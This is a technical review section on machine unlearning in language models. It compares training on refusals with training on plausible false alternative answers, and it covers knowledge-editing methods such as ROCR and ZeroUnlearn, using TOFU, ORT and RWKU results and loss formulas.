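Gu and colleagues judge an unlearned model by whether its answers express ignorance truthfully and consistently. By this standard, a made-up answer is dishonest even if it completely hides the original fact. If a model answers "I don't know" when asked for Stephen King's birth year, the user can look it up, but a false answer such as "1952" gives them no reason to. Yuan and colleagues add that when a model gives a wrong answer, the person who requested deletion can't tell whether unlearning caused the error or the model made an ordinary mistake.

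The same standard counts against many refusals. If a model responds "I don't know" but picks the right answer from four options 71% of the time, its statement is false. Gu and colleagues accept this and describe such a model as having "masked knowledge". A false birth year misleads the user about King, but a false "I don't know" misleads the user, a regulator or King himself about whether the developer removed the information.

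The wording of a refusal can avoid part of the problem. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, a model trained with plain refusals replied that it was not well-versed in the subject, while the IDK+AP model said it could not provide insights into it. The first reply is a claim of ignorance, which is false if the model still has the knowledge. The second is closer to a statement about what the model will do, and could be true either way. TOFU's list mixes both kinds, and training draws from it at random, so a user can't tell from a refusal's wording whether the model still has the fact.

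## Plausible alternative answers about invented authors

Mekala and colleagues train a model on alternative answers using AltPO (alternate preference optimization), which applies DPO with a false answer as the preferred one. They compare it on TOFU with IdkPO, which applies the same loss to the same questions but prefers an "I don't know" reply. The methods differ in little besides the preferred answer, so comparing them isolates that answer's effect better than RWKU or ORT can.

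### How the model writes its own replacements

The same model that will unlearn the facts generates five false answers to each question. The answers in the example below are shortened.

| Role in training | Answer to "What are the occupations of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents?" |
|---|---|
| True answer, rejected by both methods | Her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. |
| IdkPO's preferred answer | I don't know. |
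| AltPO's first alternative | Her father is a florist and her mother is a chef. |
| Second and third (identical) | Her father is a chef and her mother is a scientist. |
| Fourth | Her father is a dentist and her mother is a financial advisor. |
| Fifth | Her father is an audiologist and her mother is a veterinarian. |

AltPO replaces the whole answer, whereas the Harry Potter method replaced single words in running text. AltPO pairs each alternative with the true answer in the DPO loss and also trains the model normally on the retain set. Mekala and colleagues included this retain term to stop the model from making things up about other subjects, which happened when Jin and colleagues trained on false biographies without a retain term. With five alternatives per question, two passes over the data take as much computation as ten passes for the other methods.

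Independently sampled alternatives sometimes share a detail, which may mean the model is repeating something it learned instead of inventing an answer. For example, when asked how the professions of Rajeev Majumdar's parents influenced his work, the model described his father as a painter and his mother as an author in two of five alternatives. If it learned these details earlier, training on those alternatives would reinforce part of what the training is supposed to remove.

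### Forget quality, forget utility and model utility

Mekala and colleagues judge the results mainly by three measures:

- Forget quality measures how closely the model's truth ratios on the forgotten questions match those of a model that never saw the forgotten authors.
- Forget utility is the share of replies to those questions that GPT-4o mini judges coherent and consistent with the question.
- Model utility combines nine scores on retained authors, real authors and facts about the world.

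The next table shows averages over three runs in which Llama 2 7B had to forget 20 of the 200 authors.

| Model | Forget quality | Forget utility | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Never saw the forgotten authors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| IdkPO | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| NPO, no replacement | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.64 |

AltPO scores higher than IdkPO on all three measures, most clearly on fluency. IdkPO loses fluency points for gibberish rather than for refusing to answer, since the judge accepts a clear refusal as a good reply. For example, when asked about the profession of Elvin Mammadov's father, the IdkPO model replied "hh alloof. hopefully." The DPO loss may explain this, since it can fall without making the refusal likely.

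The AltPO model's answer was that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was a well-known actor and her mother a military officer, which matches none of the five alternatives above. In this case at least, the model seems to have learned to guess an occupation rather than recite one of them. Its lower marks come partly from small changes to people's names.

AltPO's advantage in fluency depends on the number of authors. When the model had to forget only two authors, the judge accepted all of IdkPO's replies and 83% of AltPO's. IdkPO still did more damage elsewhere, leaving model utility at 0.52, compared with 0.62 for AltPO.

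### What a forget quality of 0.74 means

Forget quality is easy to misread because it looks like a percentage of knowledge removed. It is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two sets of numbers through the largest gap between their cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_r \left| F_{\text{unlearned}}(r) - F_{\text{retrained}}(r) \right|$$

Here $F(r)$ is the share of questions on which a model's truth ratio is at most $r$, and "retrained" refers to the model that never saw the forgotten authors. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of truth ratios came from the same distribution. Mekala and colleagues count a p-value above 0.05 as successful forgetting, so both AltPO and IdkPO pass.

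The p-values are easier to compare when converted back into gaps from the retrained model. If each average is treated as the result of a single test on 400 questions, the gap is roughly 34 percentage points before unlearning, 6.5 after IdkPO and 5 after AltPO. The threshold of 0.05 corresponds to a gap of nearly 10 points. By this measure, both methods remove most of the difference from the retrained model, and the choice between them matters much less than the p-values of 0.74 and 0.37 suggest. With two authors there are only 40 questions, so a gap of up to about 30 points would pass.

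The scores also vary between runs and models. Across the three runs, forget quality had a spread of 0.26 for IdkPO and 0.10 for AltPO. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, AltPO scored 0.51 and IdkPO only 0.009, which fails the test. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) also tested AltPO with 20 authors and reports a forget quality of 0.58 and a model utility of 0.56 for the best of five runs. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports a forget quality of 0.994 for the same task.

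### One false answer or several

Training on a single alternative answer makes the model confident in a new falsehood. If florist is the only occupation the training data gives for Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, training keeps raising the probability of "florist".

Several alternative answers compete with each other. A model trained with cross-entropy on the five answers in the table minimizes its loss by matching how often each occupation appears, assigning 40% probability to "chef" and 20% each to "florist", "dentist" and "audiologist". The DPO loss doesn't have exactly this minimum, but the competing answers affect the model similarly. The twenty substitute names in the study by Liu and colleagues had a comparable effect on generic labels.

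Mekala and colleagues varied the number of alternative answers. In the results below, self-confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own replies about the forgotten authors.

| Alternatives per question | Forget quality | Self-confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Never saw the authors | 1.00 | 0.89 |

As the number of alternatives rises, the model's confidence falls steadily, moving further from that of a model never trained on the invented authors, while forget quality peaks at five alternatives. Lower confidence is still useful to developers worried about misinformation. Mekala and colleagues suggest that a separate check could detect and withhold uncertain replies, which would partly answer the objection that false answers are dishonest.

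With one alternative, AltPO's forget quality is 0.06, well below IdkPO's 0.37, so a question-specific falsehood is not enough to beat a refusal on this measure. Forget quality rose to 0.44 when a Llama 2 model that had never seen TOFU wrote the single alternative. Five alternatives from that model gave 0.71, about the same as five from the model that knew the authors. Falsehoods that accidentally contain true details could explain this pattern, since using several samples would reduce the effect of one bad alternative.

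### Removing the push against the true answer

AltPO makes false answers more likely and the true answer less likely. To find out which part causes the forgetting, Mekala and colleagues removed the part that makes the true answer less likely and also replaced DPO with cross-entropy. All four versions use five alternative answers.

| Loss | Trains against the true answer? | Forget quality | Forget utility |
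|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | No | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.97 |
| Cross-entropy | Yes, by gradient ascent | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| DPO | No | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.98 |
| DPO (AltPO) | Yes | 0.74 | 0.86 |

When training doesn't penalize the true answer, the model stays fluent but fails the forgetting test badly. By the same rough conversion, cross-entropy on false answers reduces the gap from 34 points to only 29. Mekala and colleagues interpret the remaining gap as retained knowledge, though the test doesn't show a gap's direction, so the model could in principle have come to favour false answers too strongly.

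This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a false answer overwrites the true one. If "florist" took the place of "civil engineer", training on false answers alone should have worked, especially since forget quality is computed from the probabilities of similarly worded false answers. Most of the measured forgetting in AltPO seems to come from training against the rejected answer, and the alternatives mainly keep the model's replies sensible. NPO's results support this reading. It uses no replacement answer and reaches a forget quality of 0.68, but only 20% of its replies make sense.

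These experiments ask the model the same questions it saw in training, with no rephrased questions, incomplete sentences or multiple-choice items. The results are good evidence that alternative answers preserve fluency and bring the model close to a retrained one on those questions, but they don't show how widely the model forgets.

### A second comparison on TOFU

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods using shared code and a wider set of measures. Dorna and Mekala also led the AltPO study, so this is not an independent check. The comparison used Llama 3.2 1B, again with 20 authors to forget, and gave each method 27 tuning trials.

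Their forgetting score combines four measures: the truth ratio, the probability of a reworded true answer, exact memorization, and extraction strength. Exact memorization is the share of tokens in the true answer that the model predicts correctly given the correct tokens before them. Extraction strength is higher when the model needs fewer opening tokens of an answer to complete the rest. In the table, higher forgetting scores mean less remaining knowledge. The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one under four membership inference attacks.

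| Training | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Never saw the forgotten authors | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Refusals, cross-entropy | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
| Refusals, DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Alternative answers, DPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| No replacement, NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to DPO raises the forgetting score for refusals by 0.48. Keeping DPO and changing the target from refusals to alternative answers raises it by only 0.07. The loss therefore matters far more than the target here, as the AltPO ablations also suggest. The low score for refusals with cross-entropy is partly due to the measures, which supply words from the true answer and so bypass much of a learned refusal. These measures can detect knowledge that a refusal hides, but they don't show how often a user would see it.

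The privacy scores also qualify the claim that AltPO comes close to retraining. AltPO and DPO refusals both score 0.06, and both models show fewer signs of training on the forgotten answers than a model that was never trained on them. Part of the disagreement may come from tuning. Mekala and colleagues chose their settings using forget quality, which requires a retrained model for comparison. Dorna and colleagues argue that a developer wouldn't have such a model, so they tuned for the most forgetting and the best utility, which can cause too much forgetting.

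It is unclear whether these scores cover reworded questions. Dorna and colleagues write that they test on paraphrased questions, but they define paraphrased probability using a reworded answer to the original question. They also give one combined forgetting score, so readers can't compare a method's results on original and reworded questions. AltPO's lead of 0.07 could come from either.

### Comparisons that vary the wording or the form

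Results on TOFU's original questions may not hold for other wordings. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* rewrote TOFU questions in 25 ways and measured the probability of the true answer after unlearning. In one example, the correct author's name had a probability of 0.827 when the request began with "Tell me" and 0.621 when the question's words were reordered. Changes to modal verbs (words such as "can" and "could") left the most knowledge accessible in all three model families. None of the three methods in that study supplies a replacement answer, so AltPO would need a similar test before anyone could conclude that it forgets broadly.

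*SAUL* (2026) pairs each TOFU question with one rewording, used only for evaluation. The rewording must change the sentence structure, copy no more than three consecutive words, and keep the question type, so a "when" question stays a "when" question. This tests sensitivity to wording, but asking the model to complete a sentence or choose from a list of options would be a larger change.

Several recent studies include AltPO in harder tests, but their designs limit what they can show about the replacement answer. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* first tested six methods on TOFU's standard questions, where AltPO, NPO and SimNPO all had forget quality above 0.9 at every size of forget set. NPO and SimNPO use no replacement answer, so this measure hardly distinguishes methods that have one from methods that don't. The study then applied adversarial and multilingual tests to these three methods and RMU.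 None of the four trains the model to refuse, so the tests can't compare refusals with alternative answers.

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) includes both targets. It examines the model's internal activations after refusal training with cross-entropy, refusal training with DPO, and AltPO. But it runs AltPO with one alternative answer per question, the setting that did worst in Mekala and colleagues' ablation, so it does not fairly test the method they recommend.

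*On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) has the most relevant design. It runs both targets on RWKU's tasks about real people, with methods including DPO towards refusals, DPO towards false passages, and AltPO. Comparing AltPO with DPO towards refusals would show the effect of the target most directly, because both use a DPO loss. Comparing refusals with false passages would again mix the effect of the target with the effect of the training text's format.

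### Incorrect answers tested with multiple choice

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained the model on plain statements and tested it with multiple-choice questions. Their method, called random incorrect answer, turns each wrong option of a question into a statement and trains the model on it. For example, a question about when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain has the correct answer 1975 and the wrong options 1971, 1973 and 1978. The model trains on statements that he became king in each of the three wrong years, and in the test it has to choose among all four years.

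They mainly used Llama 3 8B, with questions about the dates of twentieth-century events, general academic knowledge and hazardous knowledge. The model had learned all of this in its original training. They compared training on incorrect answers with RMU and with gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on true statements with ordinary training on retained text. To make the comparison fair, they chose settings for each method that lowered accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%.

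Training on incorrect answers reduced accuracy on the forgotten facts less than either RMU or gradient difference did. Deeb and Roger plot the accuracies without listing them, so the exact size of the difference is hard to state. The ranking is still informative, because the training text had presented every wrong option as true and the test should therefore have favoured training on incorrect answers.

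Accuracy may not reflect all of the change. Suppose the original model gives 1975 a probability of 85% and each of three wrong years 5%. Training might lower 1975 to 40% and raise each wrong year to 20%. The model would be much less certain, but 1975 would still be its most likely answer, so its accuracy wouldn't change. Spreading probability over several wrong answers, which helped AltPO on forget quality, can leave the correct one as the most likely.

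Deeb and Roger also tried applying the loss only to the year, in case the rest of the sentence diluted the training. This made no significant difference for incorrect answers or for gradient difference. The AltPO ablations suggest a more likely explanation for the limited forgetting, since training on random incorrect answers also lacks any direct push against the true statement. The experiment includes no refusals, so it can't show how they compare with plausible false answers. It does show that training on several plausible falsehoods doesn't guarantee much forgetting when the question takes another form.

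For all three methods, fine-tuning on some of the supposedly forgotten facts recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on the others. But for random birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model themselves, recovery stayed below 35% after training on incorrect answers or gradient difference. They suspect that facts are learned more superficially in a short round of fine-tuning and are therefore easier to remove. Models learn about TOFU's invented authors in the same way, so AltPO's results on them may overstate how well it would work on facts from a model's original training.

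## Changing only the target inside a direct weight edit

AltPO and IdkPO use the same loss and the same training questions, but Mekala and colleagues tested them only on those questions. Knowledge-editing experiments come closer to a controlled test of how widely a model forgets. Knowledge editing calculates a change to a few of the model's weights instead of fine-tuning it on examples, so researchers can swap the replacement and keep the rest of the calculation the same. Ye and colleagues did this with ROCR (rank-one concept redirection), their own method for making a model forget whatever form the question takes.

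### How ROCR redirects a name

ROCR relies on an account of how language models recall facts. When a model processes "Stephen King", its early layers gather information about him in the activations at the last token of his name. Later layers use those activations to retrieve facts such as his birth year. If the activations resembled those for "Donald Trump", the later layers would retrieve facts about Trump, whether the prompt was a question or an incomplete sentence.

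The edit changes a matrix $W$ in a layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP), the part of the layer that processes each token separately. This matrix turns an internal vector $k$ into an output $v = Wk$, which the layer adds to the token's activations. The edit has three steps:

1. Run the original model on five sentences that contain "Stephen King". Average the internal vector at the last token of his name to get $k_f$, which serves as a signature of King. His original MLP output is $v_f$, and his activations after the layer are $h_f$.
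2. Run it on sentences that contain "Donald Trump", and average the activations to get $h_t$.
3. Change $W$ so that King's signature produces a new output $v_r$ and other inputs produce the same output as before.

The new output, or redirection vector, is:

$$v_r = v_f + (h_t - h_f)$$

The layer adds its MLP output to the activations, so replacing $v_f$ with $v_r$ shifts the activations by $h_t - h_f$, from King's position to Trump's.

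The change to the matrix has a closed form, meaning that a formula gives it directly:

$$\Delta = R\,k_f^\top P\,\left(k_f k_f^\top P + I\right)^{-1}$$

Here $R = v_r - v_f$ is the desired shift, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix $P$ removes the part of a vector that lies in directions used by ordinary text, which Ye and colleagues estimate from 100,000 Wikipedia entries. Writing $p = Pk_f$ for what remains of King's signature, the formula simplifies to:

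$$\Delta = \frac{R\,p^\top}{1 + p^\top p}$$

This is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row. It adds a multiple of $R$ to the layer's output, and the multiple depends on how far the input points along $p$. For King's own signature, the edit produces a fraction $p^\top p/(1+p^\top p)$ of the full shift. If $p^\top p$ were 9, for example, that would be 90%. The vectors from Wikipedia have zero overlap with $p$, so their outputs stay the same.

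Ye and colleagues edit layers 4, 5 and 6 in their main experiments. Forgetting was weaker when they edited much deeper layers, perhaps because the model had already started retrieving facts about King. Editing too early in the model also worked less well, probably because it had not yet formed a clear representation of him. One edit takes 21 seconds, compared with up to 40 minutes for DPO.

ROCR needs only the person's name, not a forget set, so the target is not linked to a training format. Such a link was the main problem in comparing refusal training with gradient ascent on the ORT benchmark.

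### Uneven results without training questions

The table shows how much ROCR lowered the probability of the correct answer on ORT when it redirected each person to Donald Trump.

| Question form | Llama 3 8B, forgotten people | Llama 3 8B, retained facts | Mistral 7B, forgotten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 71.47% | 3.47% | 58.99% |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 59.62% | 7.82% | 44.89% |
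| Multiple choice | 24.50% | 3.13% | 18.67% |
| Spelled-out answer | 28.72% | 1.83% | 22.21% |

On Llama 3, ROCR had a larger effect on forgotten people than any of the four fine-tuning methods in every form, and it damaged retained facts far less than refusal training did. On Mistral, NPO had a larger effect than ROCR on blanks and spelled-out answers, but it also damaged retained facts much more.

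ROCR's effect still varies considerably with the form of the question. On Llama 3, its largest reduction is 2.9 times its smallest, compared with 3.1 for NPO and about 10 for refusal training. ROCR makes the model forget more than NPO does, and more precisely, but its effect is hardly more even across question forms.

Guessing accounts for only part of the weak multiple-choice result. The probability of the correct option fell from 71% to 54%, and random guessing would give it about 25%. ORT's multiple-choice items test the same facts as its blanks. To match the 60% reduction on blanks after allowing for guessing, ROCR would have had to lower the probability to about 44%. The rest of the gap may arise because the edit hides only the name. The answer still appears among the options, and the model can connect it with other details in the prompt. This can't explain the results on the spelled-out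 questions, which list no options and test the same facts as the direct questions.

### Famous people, an obscure writer and an avocado

Ye and colleagues next kept the same edit and changed only the concept that replaced the forgotten person. They chose four people with different numbers of Wikipedia page views: Donald Trump, Apple's Tim Cook, the novelist Haruki Murakami and Augustin Chaho, an obscure nineteenth-century writer. They also tried the video game Minecraft and an avocado.

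All six replacements produced substantial forgetting. Among the four people, more famous replacements worked better, with almost no exceptions. The two non-human concepts worked slightly less well, though Minecraft was still effective. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model stores more information about a famous person, and that this information competes more strongly with its information about the original person.

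The ranking uses only one person at each level of fame, so it could also reflect other differences between the four people. For example, "author" is still the correct occupation when King is redirected to Murakami, but not when he is redirected to Trump. ORT covers people in many professions, so such overlaps would affect only some of the results.

The edited models' replies show how the replacement determines the wrong answer.

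| Prompt about Stephen King | Correct answer | Redirected to Trump | Redirected to Cook | Redirected to Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His occupation, as a blank | Author | Businessman, television personality and president | Business executive and industrial designer | Physicist |
| His first published novel | *Carrie* | *The Art of the Deal* | Not a novelist | *Minecraft: The Island* |
| Where his family settled when he was 11 | Durham | Queens | Ithaca | Sweden |

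These are alternative answers, although nobody wrote them for training. They are fluent and specific to each question, so the same objection applies to them as to AltPO's false answers. They may be worse, because they attach one real person's biography to another's name. Ye and colleagues suggest that developers could include a fictional character in a model's original training and later redirect forgotten people to that character.

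### Random noise and a refusal vector

Two further versions of ROCR use a target that is not a concept. The first uses a random vector, scaled to the same length as the person's activations. The second uses a vector that Ye and colleagues adjusted over 25 steps until the model was likely to begin its reply with "Unfortunately I can't". The ordinary ROCR edit then inserts each vector.

Random noise was only slightly less effective than the other two targets, even though it gives the model no facts to recall and no refusal to produce. Most of the forgetting must therefore come from the model losing its representation of the person.

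The refusal vector beat the standard version on some prompt forms and did best on direct questions, but its effect varied more between forms. Redirecting to a real concept gave the most consistent forgetting and disturbed retained facts least. Neither version used fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, so that can't have caused the extra variation. The refusal itself seems to work better on direct questions, perhaps because "Unfortunately I can't" is a natural reply to a question but an odd way to fill a blank.

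The evidence has two limits. Ye and colleagues describe the difference as slight, much smaller than the tenfold variation they found after refusal training. They also optimized the refusal vector on a set of prompts about the person, and if most of these were direct questions, the question format could still have influenced the target.

### Three neutral targets

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, compared stock targets in a different edit. Their method also changes an MLP matrix, but it explicitly removes the original output as well as supplying a new one. It looks for a new matrix $\tilde W$ that makes three quantities small:

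$$\lVert M_f^\top \tilde W K_f\rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde W K_f - M_n\rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde W K_0 - M_0\rVert^2$$

The columns of $K_f$ are the internal vectors for the facts to forget, and $M_f$ holds the MLP's original outputs for them. The first term is zero when the new outputs are orthogonal (at right angles) to the old ones. The second term draws the new outputs towards a neutral target, $M_n$. The third term preserves the outputs $M_0$ for a sample of general knowledge with internal vectors $K_0$.

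The method makes the first term exactly zero by multiplying the old matrix by a projection that removes every direction in $M_f$. If the only forgotten output were (3, 0), for example, the projection would set the first coordinate of the layer's output to zero and leave the second free. The target then determines only the output in the remaining directions. The projection removes the same directions for every input, so the method suits small forget sets. Fifty facts take up at most 50 of the several thousand directions in the model's activations.

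Lin and colleagues tried three targets on Llama 3.2 3B: the end-of-text token, "I don't know." and "Hello." The edit uses the targets' internal representations instead of training the model to write them. MCF (Multi-CounterFact) is a set of simple facts, like ZsRE. The efficacy score is the average probability that the model gives the original answer to the original query, and the generalization score is the same probability for reworded queries. Lower is better for both. Specificity is accuracy on neighbouring facts, and higher is better.

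| Neutral target | MCF, efficacy | MCF, generalization | MCF, specificity | ZsRE, generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-text token | 0.40 ± 0.80 | 4.60 ± 2.24 | 14.90 ± 2.93 | 27.52 ± 3.87 |
| "I don't know." | 1.00 ± 1.34 | 5.70 ± 1.67 | 16.38 ± 3.50 | 26.81 ± 3.44 |
| "Hello." | 0.20 ± 0.60 | 4.80 ± 2.36 | 14.90 ± 2.70 | 27.50 ± 3.12 |

The target "I don't know." had the worst generalization score on MCF and the best on ZsRE, and all the error ranges overlap. An irrelevant greeting worked about as well as this admission of ignorance. The main experiments used ten random samples of 50 facts. If the table's ranges are standard deviations over ten such runs, chance could easily produce the 1.1-point gap between the best and worst targets on MCF.

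The ZsRE comparison is less informative because the edit caused little forgetting there, so different targets had little room to produce different results. In a separate run on 1,000 facts, the unedited model had generalization scores of 33.4 on ZsRE and 19.6 on MCF.

Removing the neutral target made somewhat more difference. On ZsRE, the average probability of the original answer rose from 27.9% to 30.0% on Llama 3.2 and from 32.7% to 36.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, but it barely changed on Qwen3 4B. Lin and colleagues conclude that removing the old output is not enough and that a target gives the edit a useful direction, but these differences are also within the spread between runs.

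The editing method had a larger effect than any of these targets. When Lin and colleagues edited 1,000 MCF facts at once, the generalization score was 14.5 with the older editor MEMIT, 10.2 with the newer AlphaEdit and 5.1 with a version of ZeroUnlearn for large forget sets. However, specificity fell in the same order, from 17.8 to 15.7 to 12.4, so some of the broader forgetting may come from a stronger edit that also damages neighbouring facts.

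ZeroUnlearn does not answer the main question about alternative answers, because all three of its targets are fixed and contain no false fact. Its generalization score also covers only reworded queries. Lin and colleagues ran ZeroUnlearn on RWKU, where the scores on the three levels of difficulty fell from 39.7 to 35.7, from 39.1 to 35.5 and from 39.1 to 34.0. These reductions are fairly even but very small, so they are weak evidence of how a successful edit would generalize.

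### Refusals written for each question

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing as Unlearning*, treat unlearning as a special case of editing in which the new answer is a refusal. They tested five existing editing methods on 40 of TOFU's questions about real people and facts, using random "I don't know" sentences as targets. For a second test, they had GPT-4 reword the questions.

The table shows results for three of the editors and a fine-tuned refusal model. The scores measure how much Llama 2 7B Chat's answers overlap with the correct ones. The model scored 0.82 before unlearning.

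| Method | Original questions | Reworded questions | Retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.69 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Refusals, fine-tuning | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 |

All four methods aim for the same kind of refusal, but their results range from almost complete forgetting to almost none, so the differences must come mainly from the procedure. AlphaEdit changes how the model processes the subject, using the same kind of projection as ROCR. GRACE keeps a separate list of edited prompts and their new outputs. Its forgetting nearly vanished on reworded questions, as we would expect if those questions often fail to match the list. WISE stores its edits in additional weights.

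Li and colleagues call the fine-tuned method "DPO", but the formula in their preprint, *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), is ordinary cross-entropy on refusals with a retain term. In their results, AlphaEdit's advantage also depends on the model. On Llama 3.1 8B, overlap on forgotten facts was higher after AlphaEdit (0.52) than after refusal fine-tuning (0.45), which means less forgetting, but AlphaEdit preserved retained facts better (0.85 against 0.62).

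Low overlap doesn't mean that the model refused. When asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, the AlphaEdit model replied "204 years ago." This counts as successful forgetting, but it is neither a refusal nor a sensible answer.

Li and colleagues therefore added a step before the edit in which the model writes its own refusal to each question. The prompt gives three examples, including "Sorry, I have no knowledge about the author name of Harry Potter." Unlike TOFU's stock replies, these refusals name both the subject and the information requested.

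When only the target changed and the editor stayed the same, the forgetting score on reworded questions (one minus the overlap) rose by 0.108, to 0.90, for AlphaEdit and by 0.075, to 0.52, for WISE. Twenty participants rated how well the refusals related to the question on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rose by 0.23, to 2.12, for AlphaEdit and by 0.39, to 3.21, for WISE. The trustworthiness rating rose slightly for AlphaEdit's replies and fell slightly for WISE's.

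The wording of the target thus mattered more here than in ZeroUnlearn. One explanation is that the targets differ from question to question, as alternative answers do, so the model can't learn the same output for all of them. The way the editor calculates its target may also matter. ROCR usually takes its target from the average representation of a concept, which isn't tied to any particular question. AlphaEdit searches for an internal vector that makes the model write the chosen words in reply to a given prompt. If those words fit the question poorly, the vector may also fit other versions of the question poorly. The gains come from one model and one set of facts, and Li and colleagues give no error ranges.

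A stock refusal has one practical advantage for editing, which is that many questions can share it. Li and colleagues therefore joined five questions into one prompt and made a single edit for all five. With these merged edits, MEMIT and another older editor, ROME, could handle 80 questions without ruining the model. MEMIT scored 1.63 and ROME 1.62 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, where 2 is ideal, compared with 1.64 for AlphaEdit. The score doesn't include reworded questions, so it doesn't measure whether the merged edits carried over to them.

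### Does this apply to ordinary fine-tuning?

An edit like ROCR changes how the model represents "Stephen King" before it retrieves any facts about him. His birth year and first novel both become harder to retrieve because the later layers no longer receive the representation that leads to them. The choice of target affects what the model retrieves instead, but has less influence on how much it forgets. This would explain why noise worked nearly as well as a famous person as the target in ROCR.

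Ordinary fine-tuning gives no such control over where the change happens. Cross-entropy loss on "I don't know" falls with any weight change that makes those words more likely, including one that only teaches the model to give that response to certain triggers and leaves King's representation intact. A different target may make a different change easier to learn. The target therefore probably matters more in fine-tuning than in ROCR, so the small differences between ROCR's targets do not show that refusals and alternative answers are interchangeable as training data.

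Yang and colleagues make a related criticism of methods based on cross-entropy, arguing that they suppress particular sequences of answer tokens, while the model's knowledge is spread across entangled internal representations. On this view, changing the training answers does not solve the basic problem.

The results may carry over better to fine-tuning that acts on activations. Dang and colleagues replaced a random vector with a refusal direction and, as in ROCR, this changed the model's replies more than the amount of forgetting.

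Editing the name also has limits that a different target can't remove. ROCR redirects everything the model knows about King, so it can't remove knowledge of his birth year and keep knowledge of his novels. It also needs his name, or something close to it, in the prompt. "Who wrote *The Shining*?" doesn't mention King, so the model might still answer correctly. Ye and colleagues published five examples of harder prompts, which use role play, a sample question and answer about King, or true hints about him, but all five name him.

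## Varying the training questions instead of the answer

In the RWKU and ORT experiments, refusal training used only direct questions, and it had much less effect when the model was given incomplete sentences instead. If the narrow range of training questions caused this gap, a developer could keep "I don't know" as the target answer and ask for each fact in more ways.

### Rewritten questions with vague answers

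*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) widens the forget set before training by using the language model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite each question in four ways.

| Variant | What changes | Example about an email address |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The wording | Can you tell me Isabella Marquez's email address? |
| Contextual | Added detail | What is her address for her professional account at XYZ Corporation? |
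| Noise | Typing errors | WhaT iz Isabella Marquez's email addres? |
| Logical | The relationship asked about | What contact information does she have that includes her email address? |

All four variants are open-ended questions, so they differ less than they appear to. The logical variant is meant to reverse a relationship, according to its instructions, but the published example hardly changes the question's meaning.

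DeepSeek-V3 also writes a new answer to each question. The answer has to stay on topic without giving names, dates, places or addresses. For example, one answer is that people can reach Marquez through an electronic messaging system with a standard address format. This is not a refusal, and it is too vague to be false. Xu and colleagues then have a language model check the answers for private details and rewrite any that fail. The instructions for this check treat birth dates as public, so it could let through an answer that kept Stephen King's birth year.

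They also split each vague answer into the start of a sentence and its ending, so that the forgetting isn't tied to the question format. For example, the model learns to continue "Isabella Marquez can be reached through" with "conventional electronic communication channels". Unlike a refusal, a vague phrase can complete a sentence naturally.

The training loss has three parts:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde D_f \cup D_g}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta \,\Vert\, p_0\right)\right]$$

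Here $\tilde D_f$ contains the rewritten prompts with their vague answers, $D_g$ is an equal number of general questions and instructions, and $D_r$ is the retain set. The first two terms are ordinary cross-entropy, and the third penalizes differences from the original model's predictions $p_0$ on the retain set. The loss does not use the true answers to the forgotten questions.

Xu and colleagues tested ReLearn on Llama 2 7B Chat, using 20 of TOFU's authors and KnowUnDo, a set of questions about private details such as addresses. Both tests use wordings that ReLearn did not train on. For TOFU, these are the original questions, since ReLearn trains only on rewritten ones. The table's forgotten column gives the share of replies that contradict the true answer or contain less than 30% of its key details. The retained column gives the share that contain more than 30% and don't contradict the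 true answer.

| Training | KnowUnDo, forgotten | KnowUnDo, retained | TOFU, forgotten | TOFU, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| ReLearn | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent, retain term | 1.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| NPO, retain term | 0.99 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

A model trained with ReLearn reveals few of the details it was meant to forget and retains far more of its other knowledge than a model trained with either alternative. Gradient ascent's perfect forgetting scores mean little because gibberish counts as forgetting, and a typical reply from that model was the word "at" repeated many times.

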